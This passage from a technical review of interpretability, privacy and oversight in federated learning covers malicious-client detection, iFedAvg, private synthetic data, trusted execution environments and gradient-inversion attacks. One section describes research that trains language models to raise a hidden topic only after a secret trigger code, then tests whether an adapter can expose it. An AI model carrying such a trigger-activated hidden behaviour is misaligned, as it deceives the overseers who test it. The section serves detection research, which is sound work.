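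Imakura and colleagues report that these trees predicted better than trees built from one party's data and about as well as trees built from pooled data. The method also works when parties hold different facts about the same people. An employer's tree could include a question about medical treatment, although the employer never sees the medical records.

A doctor could check such a tree against experience, but the analyst couldn't look at the number 0.4 and see that a clinic had recorded ten times too many visits. The tree is also a copy of the analyst's model, fitted only to the anchor records. If those records don't resemble real patients' records, the tree may look sensible and still differ from the model. Imakura and colleagues leave the question of how to build suitable anchor data to future work.

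## The case for keeping updates and explaining them

Each alternative so far gives something up to make the message readable. Parameter updates can train any model that learns from gradients, and Google already uses them for its keyboard. Defenders of updates would therefore leave the training unchanged and build tools that explain the updates to people.

Their best argument is that nobody has to read an update number by number, because adding a client's update to the global model gives a working model that an operator can test. Suppose again that one clinic's software has multiplied every visit count by ten. The operator makes up a patient with two visits, whom every model predicts will not return, and finds the smallest number of visits that changes each model's prediction. After enough local training, that number is about 30 for the faulty clinic's model and about three for the others.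 The operator now has a strong clue to the fault without having seen any records, and the clinic has sent only its usual update.

Different people can use the same model to answer different questions. Li and colleagues define interpretability in federated learning as how well one party can explain its behaviour to the others in understandable terms, and they list what each party might ask. Clients may want to know why the server excluded them or how it set their reward. Developers want to know when the model fails, and regulators want to know whether the system follows the rules. An auditor can return to a stored model with a new question, whereas a client that sends a rule or a picture has already decided what readers can learn from it.

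### Comparing clients by what their models do

*Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of testing into two plots. In each round, the server runs every client's model on a small labelled dataset of its own and draws each client as a dot on both.

The error plot shows each model as a dot, positioned by its errors on every reference record. A standard compression method reduces each model's list of errors to two coordinates, with a perfect model at the centre. If one clinic's model is wrong only about the first reference patient and another's only about the second, the two are equally accurate, but their dots lie apart because they make different mistakes.

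The other plot uses counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the smallest plausible change to a record that would change the model's prediction, such as going from two visits to three. Each client trains a small extra network to generate counterfactuals and sends that network to the server with its model. The server uses each client's network to generate a set of counterfactuals for the reference records, measures the distance between every pair of sets, and plots clients with similar sets close together.

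Connecting a client's dots from successive rounds shows its trajectory. When Fenoglio and colleagues placed an attacker among honest clients, the honest trajectories tended to converge while the attacker's stood apart. If the attacker sent noisy models, its trajectory wandered around the global model's path. If it reversed the direction of training, its trajectory kept moving the opposite way.

These plots show an operator which client differs, but not always why. With patient records, the operator could look at the counterfactuals and find the 30 visits. In the image experiments, the generator altered a network's internal numbers instead of the pictures, so the operator would have only the dots on the plot. Fenoglio and colleagues already knew who the attacker was when they interpreted the plots themselves, although other groups have had experts review similar visual tools.

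### Using the same information to weight clients

The server can also use these comparisons automatically. Client $k$'s share of the new global model is:

$$s_k=\frac{a_k/d_k}{\sum_j a_j/d_j}$$

Here $a_k$ falls from 1 to 0 as the client's dot moves away from the centre of the error plot, and $d_k$ is the average distance between the client's counterfactuals and those of the other clients. Suppose five similar clinics each have $a=0.8$ and $d=1$, while a sixth has $a=0.4$ and $d=4$. The sixth clinic gets about 2% of the weight, instead of the 17% it would get under equal weighting. The server averages each client's scores over 30 rounds, so one odd round does little harm.

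Fenoglio and colleagues tested this weighting without an attacker and under four attacks, such as flipping labels or adding noise. The table gives the average accuracy over the five conditions. They compared the weighting with four established defences that use only the updates, for example by taking the median of each entry.

| Dataset | Best alternative | Errors only | Counterfactuals only | Both |
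|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Diabetes | 70.6% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| MNIST (10,000 images) | 71.9% | 74.3% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (10,000 images) | 94.7% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

Counterfactuals were more useful than errors on every dataset. Fenoglio and colleagues explain that an honest client with unusual data can also perform badly, so errors alone don't reliably identify malicious clients. When there was no attacker, the combined weighting was about one percentage point less accurate than FedAvg on both medical datasets.

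The comparison favours the new method because none of the alternatives had the server's clean, labelled data. For breast cancer, the server held labelled data from 89 patients, while the average client trained on data from only 77. The experiments did not include other defences that use server data, such as FLTrust.

This method also changes the updates slightly. The extra network added 1.8% to 7.6% to the size of the image model, depending on its design. Training it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, which was 74.7% on the diabetes data, compared with 74.2% for the ordinary model.

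### Parameters with a stated meaning

Another option is to add a few parameters whose meaning is clear from the start. Roschewitz, Corinzia and colleagues (2021), in *iFedAvg*, put a simple layer in front of the shared network. It adjusts each input separately:

$$f_{\text{in}}(x)=(x+b)\odot w$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each input has its own shift $b$ and scale $w$. The shifts start at 0 and the scales at 1, so the layer leaves its inputs unchanged at first. Each client learns its own shifts and scales and keeps them local, while the server averages the rest of the network as usual.

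Roschewitz and colleagues illustrate this with clinics whose patients differ in age. Each clinic first standardises its data, so that every input has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average age is 8 at a children's clinic and 80 at a geriatric clinic, the shared network receives the same value, 0, for an 8-year-old at the first and an 80-year-old at the second, although age may matter a great deal.

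The new layer can restore the difference. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 years at the children's clinic and 8 at the geriatric clinic, and the shared network measures age in units of 20 years from 44. The children's clinic then needs a shift of −9 and a scale of 0.2, and the geriatric clinic needs a shift of 4.5 and a scale of 0.4. A 12-year-old enters the layer as 1 and leaves it as 0.2 × (1 − 9) = −1.6, which is 32 years below 44, or 12. Anyone comparing the two clinics' shifts could see which clinic has older patients. Real shifts won't match the ages this closely, and Roschewitz and colleagues say that a value means little unless compared with other clients' values.

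iFedAvg was tested on two public sensor datasets and on the records of 13,552 patients from 16 Ebola treatment centres in West Africa, with each centre as a client. With the patient records, the tasks were to diagnose Ebola and to predict survival. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is the best. Each cell gives the average score across clients, followed by the score of the worst-performing client.

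| Task | FedAvg | Each client alone | iFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola diagnosis | 0.773, 0.452 | 0.844, 0.654 | 0.867, 0.790 |
| Ebola survival | 0.670, 0.575 | 0.662, 0.560 | 0.669, 0.581 |
| Vehicle type | 0.871, 0.398 | 0.939, 0.884 | 0.928, 0.874 |
| Human activity | 0.967, 0.909 | 0.993, 0.974 | 0.994, 0.950 |

iFedAvg helped most with diagnosis, especially at the worst-performing centre. It made almost no difference for survival, and clients identifying vehicles would have done slightly better alone.

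The layer also exposed a real fault in the data. At a centre in Foya, diarrhoea looked like a clear sign of Ebola because the records of patients who tested negative often didn't show whether they had diarrhoea. iFedAvg flagged the diarrhoea input for Foya. A model trained only at Foya would have learned the false pattern and still scored well on Foya's patients. This is the best evidence in this line of work that explaining parameters can uncover a data problem.

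But the layer alone wasn't enough to find the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed the cause by comparing Foya's records with those of the other centres. A federated operator can't do that and would have to ask Foya to check.

The method used by Roschewitz and colleagues may also produce many false leads. It flags any value more than two standard deviations from the average across clients, so with 16 centres and 30 inputs, chance alone could produce about 20 flags. The researchers accept that the false-positive rate may be considerable, because their aim is to find potential problems.

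Some faults in the data don't affect the layer. If a clinic multiplies every visit count by ten, standardising the data removes the error before the data reaches the layer. The error then doesn't harm the model, but an operator who wanted to correct the clinic's records would not learn about it.

The clinics could share their average ages instead. Roschewitz and colleagues object that averages may reveal private information and that people would have to check every input, whereas iFedAvg learns only the shifts that help the model. The last point is a real advantage. But they don't test their claim that the learned values are more private, and in the example above the shifts clearly reveal which clinic treats children. They also warn that others could use shared shifts to discriminate against a client, and suggest concealing the clients' identities, but then the operator wouldn't know which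 clinic to ask.

### Describing a change in words

In a deep network, nearly all the weights lack a stated meaning. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, try to describe changes to such weights in plain English. They start from the idea that a language model already uses its changed weights to produce text, so it might learn to report the change as well. Their method has three steps:

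1. Make thousands of copies of a language model and train each one further on a known topic, such as the NBA.
2. Train a single adapter so that any of these copies, with the adapter attached, correctly answers the question "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Attach the adapter to a new copy whose topic it has never encountered, and ask the same question.

To make the test harder, they trained each copy to bring up its topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 copies to train the adapter and 100 to test it. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For comparison, the last column gives the average score when a language model guessed the topic from a copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions.

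| Model | Average score | Answers scored 5 | Answers scored 1 | Average from 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.29 | 68% | 7% | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 87% | 0% | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.71 | 84% | 3% | 1.82 |
| Gemma3-1B | 4.14 | 72% | 16% | 1.46 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 86% | 0% | 1.55 |

Testing a client's model on reference records can miss behaviour that those records don't trigger. The adapter found the hidden topic without the code, but an operator who received only the model's answers to shared prompts would probably have missed it.

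In a second test, Goel and colleagues trained each copy on 100 invented news stories about one event and asked for the headline. The descriptions scored 5 for 46% of the Qwen3-4B copies and 66% of the Gemma3-4B copies. Some wrong answers were as fluent as the right ones. In one case the true headline was about removing armed officers from schools, but the model reported a campaign to remove school uniforms.

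The method works only within narrow limits. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on Qwen3-4B's news stories, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, about as low as without an adapter. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters found none of the 100 codes on any of the five models. The main tests also used small, restricted weight changes. When training had changed all the parameters, the average score stayed high for Gemma3-4B (4.58) but fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, with 43% of answers scored 1.

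Goel and colleagues did not test the method on federated updates, which would be harder to describe. Each copy in their experiments had learned one thing, while a hospital's update mixes the effects of thousands of records. They also trained each of their adapters for one fixed model, whereas the global model changes every round. By their timings, making the 4,660 copies of Qwen3-4B takes about 38 hours on one GPU and costs about $75, so repeating it every round would be impractical. If clients share only adapters, the main model stays fixed, but each client's adapter also contains what other clients taught it in earlier rounds.

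Other researchers compare a model's internal features before and after further training, using methods such as sparse crosscoders. Goel and colleagues say these methods are better at isolating detailed changes, while their own method summarizes the overall change in words.

### Scoring contributions

Many of the tools in Li and colleagues' survey score how much each client, record or input matters, rather than describing an update. A common score is the Shapley value, a client's average contribution over all the orders in which clients could join. Suppose a model is 50% accurate with no clinics, 70% with either of two clinics and 75% with both. A clinic adds 20 percentage points if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 12.5 points. With ten clients there are 1,024 possible groups to evaluate, so practical methods estimate the value.

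A score like this can help a server share out rewards, but a low score may mean that a clinic has faulty records or just that its patients are similar to another clinic's. Researchers can check whether a score is accurate by removing the clients it ranks highest, retraining and seeing whether performance drops. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the check doesn't show whether people understand the score. Li and colleagues found that researchers had not directly evaluated the quality of the explanations these methods produce, or measured how much private information they reveal.

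### Limits and the defenders' replies

Most of these tools need each client's own update, which secure aggregation hides. Defenders can reply that the operator could explain the combined update instead. Goel and colleagues' method, for instance, needs only the weights before and after a change. But one faulty hospital among 50 might barely affect the combined update, and the operator still wouldn't know which hospital was at fault.

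Clients could also explain their own updates before sending them, so that a participant might read how an update would change the model. In iFedAvg, the server needs only the average of the shared network, so secure aggregation could in principle hide each client's update to that network while clients publish their shifts separately.

Averaged explanations can also be accurate. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues found only one study that measured how federated training affects explanations. Its models predicted taxi journey times. Individual clients' models ranked the inputs differently, but their combined rankings agreed with those of a model trained on pooled data.

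Some groups may not need to hide individual updates. A few hospitals, for example, might trust a common server with them, and research in this area mostly involves small groups. Only nine of the 37 studies that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed used a real federated network, and none of those had more than 12 clients. The argument is much weaker for networks of millions of phones.

The need for reference data is a problem mainly for Fenoglio and colleagues, who suggest that the server could generate synthetic records instead. They also left one client's data out of the reference set and found that that client's scores still overlapped with those of other honest clients. The result is encouraging, but they call it preliminary, and it concerns the weighting. The operator still won't see how a client's model handles a snow-covered car if no reference photograph shows one.

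An explanation, unlike a representative, is separate from what the server trains on, so it can be wrong, as the school uniforms show. Clients could exploit this. In Fenoglio and colleagues' method, each client trains the network that generates its own counterfactuals, and the attackers in their tests didn't know how the server would check them. An attacker who did know could try to make its counterfactuals look ordinary.

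Defenders can point out that readable messages mislead people too. LR-XFL's rules and its network disagreed on one in five intensive-care patients. Explanation tools at least allow a clear test, because researchers can plant a known change in a model and count how often the tool finds it, as Goel and colleagues did with thousands of models. But the success rate applies only to the kind of change they planted, as the failure to transfer between topics and news shows.

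The more modest defence is that an explanation only has to show people where to look. At Foya, a flag on one input would have been enough for staff to check their own records. This works if the client is honest and willing to look, but an attacker would report that its data are fine.

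## The case for keeping individual contributions unread

Readable messages and explanation tools usually let somebody look at what one clinic or phone has sent, and supporters of the third approach think nobody should. Secure aggregation is designed to stop the operator from inspecting a single client, so an operator who wants to read each client's message has to switch it off. The operator may learn from a masked sum that someone in a group of phone users typed "chemotherapy", but readable individual messages could also show who typed it.

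Daly and colleagues warn that a compromised service provider could exploit individual updates, just as a dishonest one could, so an operator's promise to be careful would not remove the risk. An intruder could use a readable update without having to decode it. The researchers want to limit what each party can see at each stage, and to release only results that would be much the same with or without any one user's data.

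Reading every contribution is also impractical on large networks. Training with 1,000 phones per round for 1,000 rounds produces a million messages, which would take one person about 2,800 hours to read at ten seconds each. The operator would have to rely on samples or summaries anyway, and a summary doesn't have to expose any individual.

### What engineers look for in data

Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, list six reasons why engineers normally look at data:

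- to check random examples for basic mistakes, such as wrongly split words
- to find out why a model gets certain examples wrong
- to see which words or classes the model doesn't know
- to investigate poor results for particular groups or users
- to label examples by hand
- to find kinds of data that are missing from the training set

They argue that none of these tasks requires any particular user's data, because the engineer is looking for patterns that hold across many users. If a software update has multiplied visit counts by ten at hundreds of clinics, an engineer can discover this from made-up patients with 30 visits, without seeing Ada's record.

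Their substitute for looking at data is a generator, a model that produces new examples resembling the clients' data. The engineer turns the reason for looking into a selection rule, such as "only examples the model gets wrong", and the phones train the generator on the data that fit. Training runs in the usual rounds, and each phone shrinks any update longer than a fixed cap $S$ to that length. The server averages the updates from $m$ phones and adds random noise to every entry, with this standard deviation:

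$$\sigma=\frac{zS}{m}$$

One phone can move the average by at most $S/m$, so $z$ measures the noise relative to that limit. The engineer sees only the trained generator and its output. Augenstein and colleagues assume that the server adds the noise as promised.

### A planted fault in text

Their first test used posts by about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to simulate a keyboard that predicts the next word. They planted a fault that joined the first two words of some sentences, so "Good day" became a single unknown word. An engineer would notice more unknown words than usual but couldn't look at them.

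Two generators helped explain the increase. The first was the next-word model itself, which can also generate sentences. Unusually many of these began with an unknown word. The second was trained only on the unknown words and could spell out new ones. The table shows the results when the fault affected different shares of the sentences.

| Sentences affected | Unknown words in the data | Joined words among the generator's top 20 |
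|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.52% | 0 |
| 1% | 6.63% | 0 |
| 10% | 7.60% | 9 |
| 100% | 17.89% | 20 |

Without the fault, the top words were programming terms such as "regex" and "xcode". When the fault affected 10% of sentences, the list began with "i have" and "i am", which points directly to the cause. When it affected 1% of sentences, which was still over a million, no sign of it appeared in the top 20.

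The privacy guarantee was weak. An $\varepsilon$ of 9.22 means one person's data could make an outcome up to about 10,000 times as likely. That figure also covers only one model, and Augenstein and colleagues note that the privacy losses from all models trained on the same data need to be counted together.

### A planted fault in images

In the second test, Augenstein and colleagues simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques, using letters and digits written by 3,400 people. A faulty update swapped black and white in the images on half of the phones, and the app started to misread most characters on those phones.

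They used a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real images, so the phones train it under differential privacy and the server trains the generator. The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, so the same privacy guarantee covers both.

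They trained one such pair on data from the users for whom the app worked best and another on data from those for whom it worked worst. The generated characters were crude, but comparing the two sets made the swapped colours obvious. After they removed the fault and trained again, the swapped images disappeared. Grouping the characters by whether they had been read correctly, instead of grouping the users, also revealed the fault.

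However, the simulation used only ten users per round and had an $\varepsilon$ of about ten million, which gives no protection. Augenstein and colleagues calculate that a real app with two million users could reach an $\varepsilon$ between 1.48 and 2.38. Their simulation used $S=0.1$ and $z=0.01$, so the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.0001. With 1,000 users per round and $z=1$, it would be 1 × 0.1 / 1,000, which is also 0.0001. The generator would be trained with the same amount of noise, but each user would have a hundredth of the influence. The reasoning is plausible, but they didn't run the larger version.

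Both tests show that a private generator can reproduce a common fault clearly enough for a person to recognise it. But Augenstein and colleagues planted the faults and interpreted the samples themselves, so the tests don't show how often an engineer would find an unknown fault.

### Synthetic text since 2019

Large language models have since made it much easier to produce realistic text. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google uses such models to write the kind of messages people type on phones, without giving them any user data. Staff can read this text before using it, to debug an application and check for privacy problems. Pretraining Gboard's small models on it gave 22.8% higher relative next-word accuracy than pretraining on ordinary web text. Google still had to train the models on users' data afterwards.

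Private data can also influence how much weight synthetic text gets. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes a method in which a small model trained privately on phones helps to score the synthetic samples, and more representative samples get more weight.

Apple writes synthetic emails on many topics and sends numerical descriptions of them to phones whose owners have opted in. Each phone compares these descriptions with a few recent emails and reports the closest match, with noise added. Staff can read the synthetic emails and see which are chosen most often, but they can't see what any one phone chose.

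These methods produce more fluent text than the 2019 generators, but they may be worse at revealing unexpected faults. Augenstein and colleagues' generator produced "i have" as one word because it was trained on the faulty data. A phone in Apple's system can only choose among emails that Apple has supplied, so if a fault garbled everyone's emails, the phones would still report the nearest sensible message.

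*Private federated learning using preference-optimized synthetic data* uses client feedback to train the language model that writes the text, which might reduce this problem. The method closed up to 58% of the performance gap between private and non-private training, compared with 28% for earlier synthetic-data methods. But these figures measure how useful the text is for training, not whether a person could find a fault in it.

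### Counts from many devices

Operators often need only an overall number. Federated analytics lets engineers answer questions about data on many devices while seeing only the combined result. In an example from Google Research's *Federated Analytics*, the system adds up the rates at which hundreds of phones recognise songs before engineers see the result.

A harder task, also on Augenstein and colleagues' list, is finding words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google's system adds noise to the count of each word and releases only words whose counts exceed a threshold. Staff receive a list of common words with approximate counts. The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the previous method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users.

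*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Google's Recorder app. A language model sorts transcripts by topic, and staff see a chart of noisy topic frequencies but no transcripts. The chart shows what people record, but wouldn't necessarily reveal poor transcription.

### Server code that outsiders can check

All this depends on the server doing what its operator claims. Google's newer systems therefore process the data in trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a computer that hide their memory even from the machine's administrators and can prove which program is running. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, use them to train Gboard models:

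1. Google publishes the programs that may process the data in a public log that it can't secretly change.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and attaches a policy that names the permitted programs.
3. A key service, which also runs in a trusted execution environment, gives the decryption keys only to those programs.
4. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the result.

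The phones now upload their training data, which the original form of federated learning was designed to avoid. In return, outsiders can read the program that will process the data before any phone sends its data. Google's staff can see the released models and which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what the uploads contain.

The change also improved training. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, an English model worked as well as the existing one while using a third of the privacy budget, a measure of how much the results may reveal. It trained in three weeks instead of two months. A Japanese model learned from 17.8 million uploads, while the older system had reached only 8.5 million devices over 38 days and drew disproportionately on phones that were often available. Better coverage also helps oversight, because a summary can't show problems on phones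 that never take part.

Anyone can read the programs, but they may not show everything a participant wants to know. In Cheu and colleagues' system, the published policy fixes the privacy settings but not how each upload is processed before the results are combined. An outsider could confirm that Google sees only noisy totals without knowing what the analyst asked the language model. This falls short of the readable summary of purpose that Daly and colleagues set as a goal in 2024.

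The hardware isn't perfect either. Cheu and colleagues assume that its manufacturer doesn't collude with the operator, and they don't yet protect against side channels, such as clues from a program's timing or memory use. By September 2026, Daly, Xiao and colleagues had trained models with up to ten million parameters, far smaller than current language models. They say they have only begun to explore synthetic data on this system. Engineers therefore can't yet rely on the system for the private samples Augenstein and colleagues proposed in 2019.

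### Rare faults and bad clients

One objection to keeping contributions unread is that combined results hide rare faults. Differential privacy guarantees that a fault in a single client will be hard to detect. Suppose an operator sets an alarm on results released with an $\varepsilon$ of ln 3, the figure that Van Overveldt and Ramage give for each device's weekly contribution. If the alarm goes off by mistake 1% of the time, adding one faulty phone can at most triple that chance, so the operator would catch the phone no more than 3% of the time, ignoring the small allowance $\delta$. The limit is 9% for two faulty phones and 81% for four, and it disappears for five or more.

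Apple adjusts the noise it adds so that it can discover a term in custom emoji requests only after hundreds of people have used it. This protects a person who makes an unusual request, but it also hides rare problems.

Engineers could look for rare faults in a narrower group, as Augenstein and colleagues did when they selected the users with the worst results. But a fault on 1% of phones would affect at most about 4% of the worst-served quarter. A stricter cut-off would make the fault stand out more, but protecting the privacy of a smaller group is harder. In Augenstein and colleagues' projections, $\varepsilon$ rose from 1.48 for a group of 1.25 million users to 2.38 for a group of 250,000. The method also misses faults that don't reduce the model's accuracy.

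Defenders can reply that a single broken phone does little harm. If each round includes 5,000 phones and the system caps the length of every update, one phone can move the average by at most a five-thousandth of the cap. This argument is convincing for a keyboard used by millions of people, but much less so for ten hospitals, where each could contribute a tenth of the average and the operator needs to know which one to contact about a fault.

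For hospitals and clinics, it makes more sense to protect each patient and let the operator see figures for each institution. Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients reports its average number of visits, capping each patient's count at 100. One patient can change the average by at most 0.1. Enough noise for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 visits, so an average near 25 instead of 2.5 would be easy to notice. At a clinic with four patients, like Ada's, the noise would be about 35 visits and would hide the error. This compromise lets the operator read a single client's message, but it still protects individual patients.

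A program running inside a trusted execution environment could also examine contributions that no person may read. It could compare clients' updates, give less weight to suspicious ones and release only the final model. This would avoid the conflict between secure aggregation and defences such as Fenoglio and colleagues', though Daly, Xiao and colleagues don't test this approach. The operator would have a safer model but might still not know which client to contact.

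Deliberate attacks require checks on the clients as well. Zhang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, present verification as a way to guard against participants who misbehave. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* names trusted execution environments and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing its data. Intel's OpenFL system can run training in protected hardware at each client, so that the server can confirm which code produced an update before using it. A clinic whose software multiplies every visit count by ten would still pass this check, because the check covers the training code and not the data.

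## Whether legible messages expose more private data

A readable message exposes more than an update only if the recipient can learn something from it that a program couldn't already extract from the update. A fair comparison therefore assumes that the recipient has good software in both cases. Researchers usually measure exposure by either how much of a record an attacker can rebuild or how often membership inference succeeds.

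### What attackers now recover from updates

Gradient inversion means rebuilding training data from a gradient or update. Some attacks solve equations, like the division that recovered Ada's record. Others start with a guess and adjust it until its gradient resembles the one the client sent.

Attacks that solve equations have improved a lot. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, earlier ones recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters. Their own passive attack recovers nearly all of a batch of up to 128, along with the labels. An attacker who can also manipulate the model recovers more than 90% of a batch of several hundred.

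Guessing attacks are less reliable. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) finds that they work worse on well-trained models and on batches where many examples share a label. *CENSOR* (2025) similarly reports that most of the threat comes in the first few passes through the data. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a server that follows the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern systems this way, even from a batch containing only one image.

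But small design choices can matter. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports attacks on image transformers in a setup where clients train only small adapters. For single CIFAR-10 images, using the gradients of the position-encoding parameters raised the reconstructions' SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79. Valadi and colleagues' conclusion also covers only guessing attacks, so it doesn't contradict the results for attacks that solve equations.

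When the training data is text, even another client can recover some of it. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker that follows the protocol and sees only the global models the server sends to every client. The attacker can use these models to work out the other clients' combined gradient. In one test, four clients contributed 32 short film-review texts each, and the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 word for word, without producing any false ones. It also recovered names and phone numbers from a batch of business emails. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need any individual update.

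The attack recovered only 41–43% of 512 short texts, and close to none in the largest tests. With texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. It works best on models with a particular internal layout. On GPT-2, a reduced version produced 38 correct sentences and 19 wrong ones across all tests. Like GPT-2, small models on phones commonly use the same parameters to read and to predict words, which makes it harder to tell which words a client typed. Phones may therefore be less exposed than hospitals that fine-tune a larger model.

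*SOMP* (2026) reports much better results on GPT-2 for an attacker at the server. Its reconstructions scored 95–99.8 out of 100 for matching words, even after clients had trained for 2 to 20 passes through their data. Shrikanth and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description and recovered no complete sentences. However, they mixed several clients' texts and gave no credit for partial matches, so both results could be right.

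### What a representative adds

The comparison between a representative and a gradient follows from the method's definition. The results below are derivations, not published findings.

A representative reveals at least as much as its own gradient. The server computes that gradient from the model, the point and its label in order to train, so any attack on the gradient also works on the representative. In the clinic's model, the gradient also reveals as much as the representative, because dividing the gradient gives back the point.

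However, a representative doesn't always reveal more than the batch's gradient. If the representative's gradient matches the batch's exactly, the server learns everything it could have learned from the batch's gradient. If a mismatch remains, as it did for Ada and Cora, the server gets only an approximation, and the representative may lack details that the exact gradient contains.

The point does give away one thing very directly. The client may move it only a distance $s$ from the batch average, so:

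$$\|x^r-\bar x\|_2=\|\delta^*\|_2\le s$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.3 and the server has this value. The representative for Ada and Cora was (2.79, 1.19). Visits and medicines are whole numbers and the client reports a batch size of two, so each average must be a multiple of 0.5. The only point that fits within 0.3 of the representative is (3, 1), the true average. The server can therefore calculate that the two patients had a total of six earlier visits and take a total of two medicines.

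If the operator already knows Ada's record, it can find Cora's too. Doubling the representative and subtracting Ada's record, (2, 1), gives (3.58, 1.38), which rounds to Cora's true record, (4, 1). In general, the error of this estimate is at most:

$$\|(2x^r-x_1)-x_2\|_2=2\,\|x^r-\bar x\|_2\le 2s$$

The exact gradient would be no safer here, because the operator could subtract Ada's share and divide the remainder to get (4, 1) again. So replacing a single-step gradient with a representative doesn't improve Cora's privacy, but it doesn't reduce it much either.

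Larger batches make individual records harder to recover. If the operator knows all but one of $B$ records, the error in its estimate of the last one can be as large as $Bs$, or about 19 visits for a batch of 64 with the same $s$. But an average can expose everyone in a batch of any size. If a yes-or-no column for some diagnosis averages exactly 1, every patient in the batch has that diagnosis. A representative with a value close to 1 in that column would strongly suggest the same.

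The disadvantage of representatives is clearer when they are compared with updates that combine many local steps or are hidden by secure aggregation. In those cases the server doesn't receive a single-step gradient for each client, but with representatives it still receives the approximate average of every batch.

### Why representatives don't add up

Secure aggregation does not solve this problem, because it would give the server only the sum of the representatives. The server can't train on that sum, because the gradient is not a linear function of the input. This conclusion is also a derivation, and the clinic's numbers are enough to demonstrate it.

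Suppose Ada and Cora belong to different clinics, and each clinic sends its patient's record as the representative. With model weights (1, 0), the average of the two records' bias gradients is −0.069. If the server received only the sum of the records, it could train on their average, (3, 1), but the bias gradient there is −0.047, about 30% too small in magnitude.

Averaging records with different labels is worse. With the weights at zero, the average of Ada's and Ben's weight gradients is (−0.5, 0.5). Their average record is (1, 2) with a label of 0.5, which the model already predicts, so this record's gradient is zero and training on it doesn't change the weights.

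Each clinic could put its representative's gradient through secure aggregation, since gradients can be summed. But then nobody could look at the representative, so the clinic might as well send the real gradient. Plain averages can also be combined this way if each clinic sends its total and its number of records. The server would see one average patient per class across all clinics, which is readable but matches the gradient less well. Votes work too, because the server needs only the number of votes for each class. Condensed images and written answers have the same problem as representatives, since a sum of photographs or paragraphs is neither readable nor much use for training.

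### The dispute over condensed images

A condensed image draws on many photographs, so it may seem to protect each of them. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, argued that it does. They considered $m$ synthetic images made from a much larger number $n$ of real ones, and derived a limit on how much one real image can change the distribution of the trained model's parameters:

$$O(m/n)$$

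With 500 synthetic images made from 50,000 real ones, $m/n$ is 0.01. The paper also reported that membership inference was almost no better than guessing against models trained on condensed images, and that the images didn't look like the originals. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

In *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) found a mistake in the main comparison. Dong and colleagues had compared condensation with training on a random 1% of the real images. They reported an attack advantage (how far the attacker beats guessing, on a scale up to 100%) of 92.8% for the random sample and about 1% for condensation. But they had tested the attack on the full dataset for condensation, and only on the selected images and an equal number of others for the random sample. On the full dataset, the attack advantage for the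 random sample was 1.6%. Condensation was therefore not measurably more private than training on a random 1% of the images.

Carlini and colleagues also criticised the theory. It assumes that training picks models in a random way that already satisfies differential privacy, so it assumes much of what it is meant to prove. And in the simplified linear case that Dong and colleagues analysed, condensation only shifts the starting images until their average matches that of the real data. This happened to the copies of Ada's and Cora's records, which moved by half a visit and half a medicine. If the starting points are a random sample of real records, they hardly move.

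An average over all images can also hide a serious leak of a few of them. Carlini and colleagues built two datasets that differed by one image, which belonged to a class with only one or two images. An attacker could tell every time, from models trained on the condensed data, which dataset the client had used.

Later work clarifies where the leak comes from. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) gave some CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and tried to detect them from the final model. They chose wrong labels because models tend to memorise such examples. The table shows how many they detected while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the images that weren't in the data. Trajectory matching makes synthetic images that lead a model through similar parameter values during training as training on the real images would. DP-SGD is the standard way to train with differential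 privacy and uses no synthetic images.

| Method | Starting images | Accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private images | 84.33% | 18.02% |
| Distribution matching | Random noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching | Images from elsewhere | 75.00% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching | Private images | 81.81% | 1.51% |
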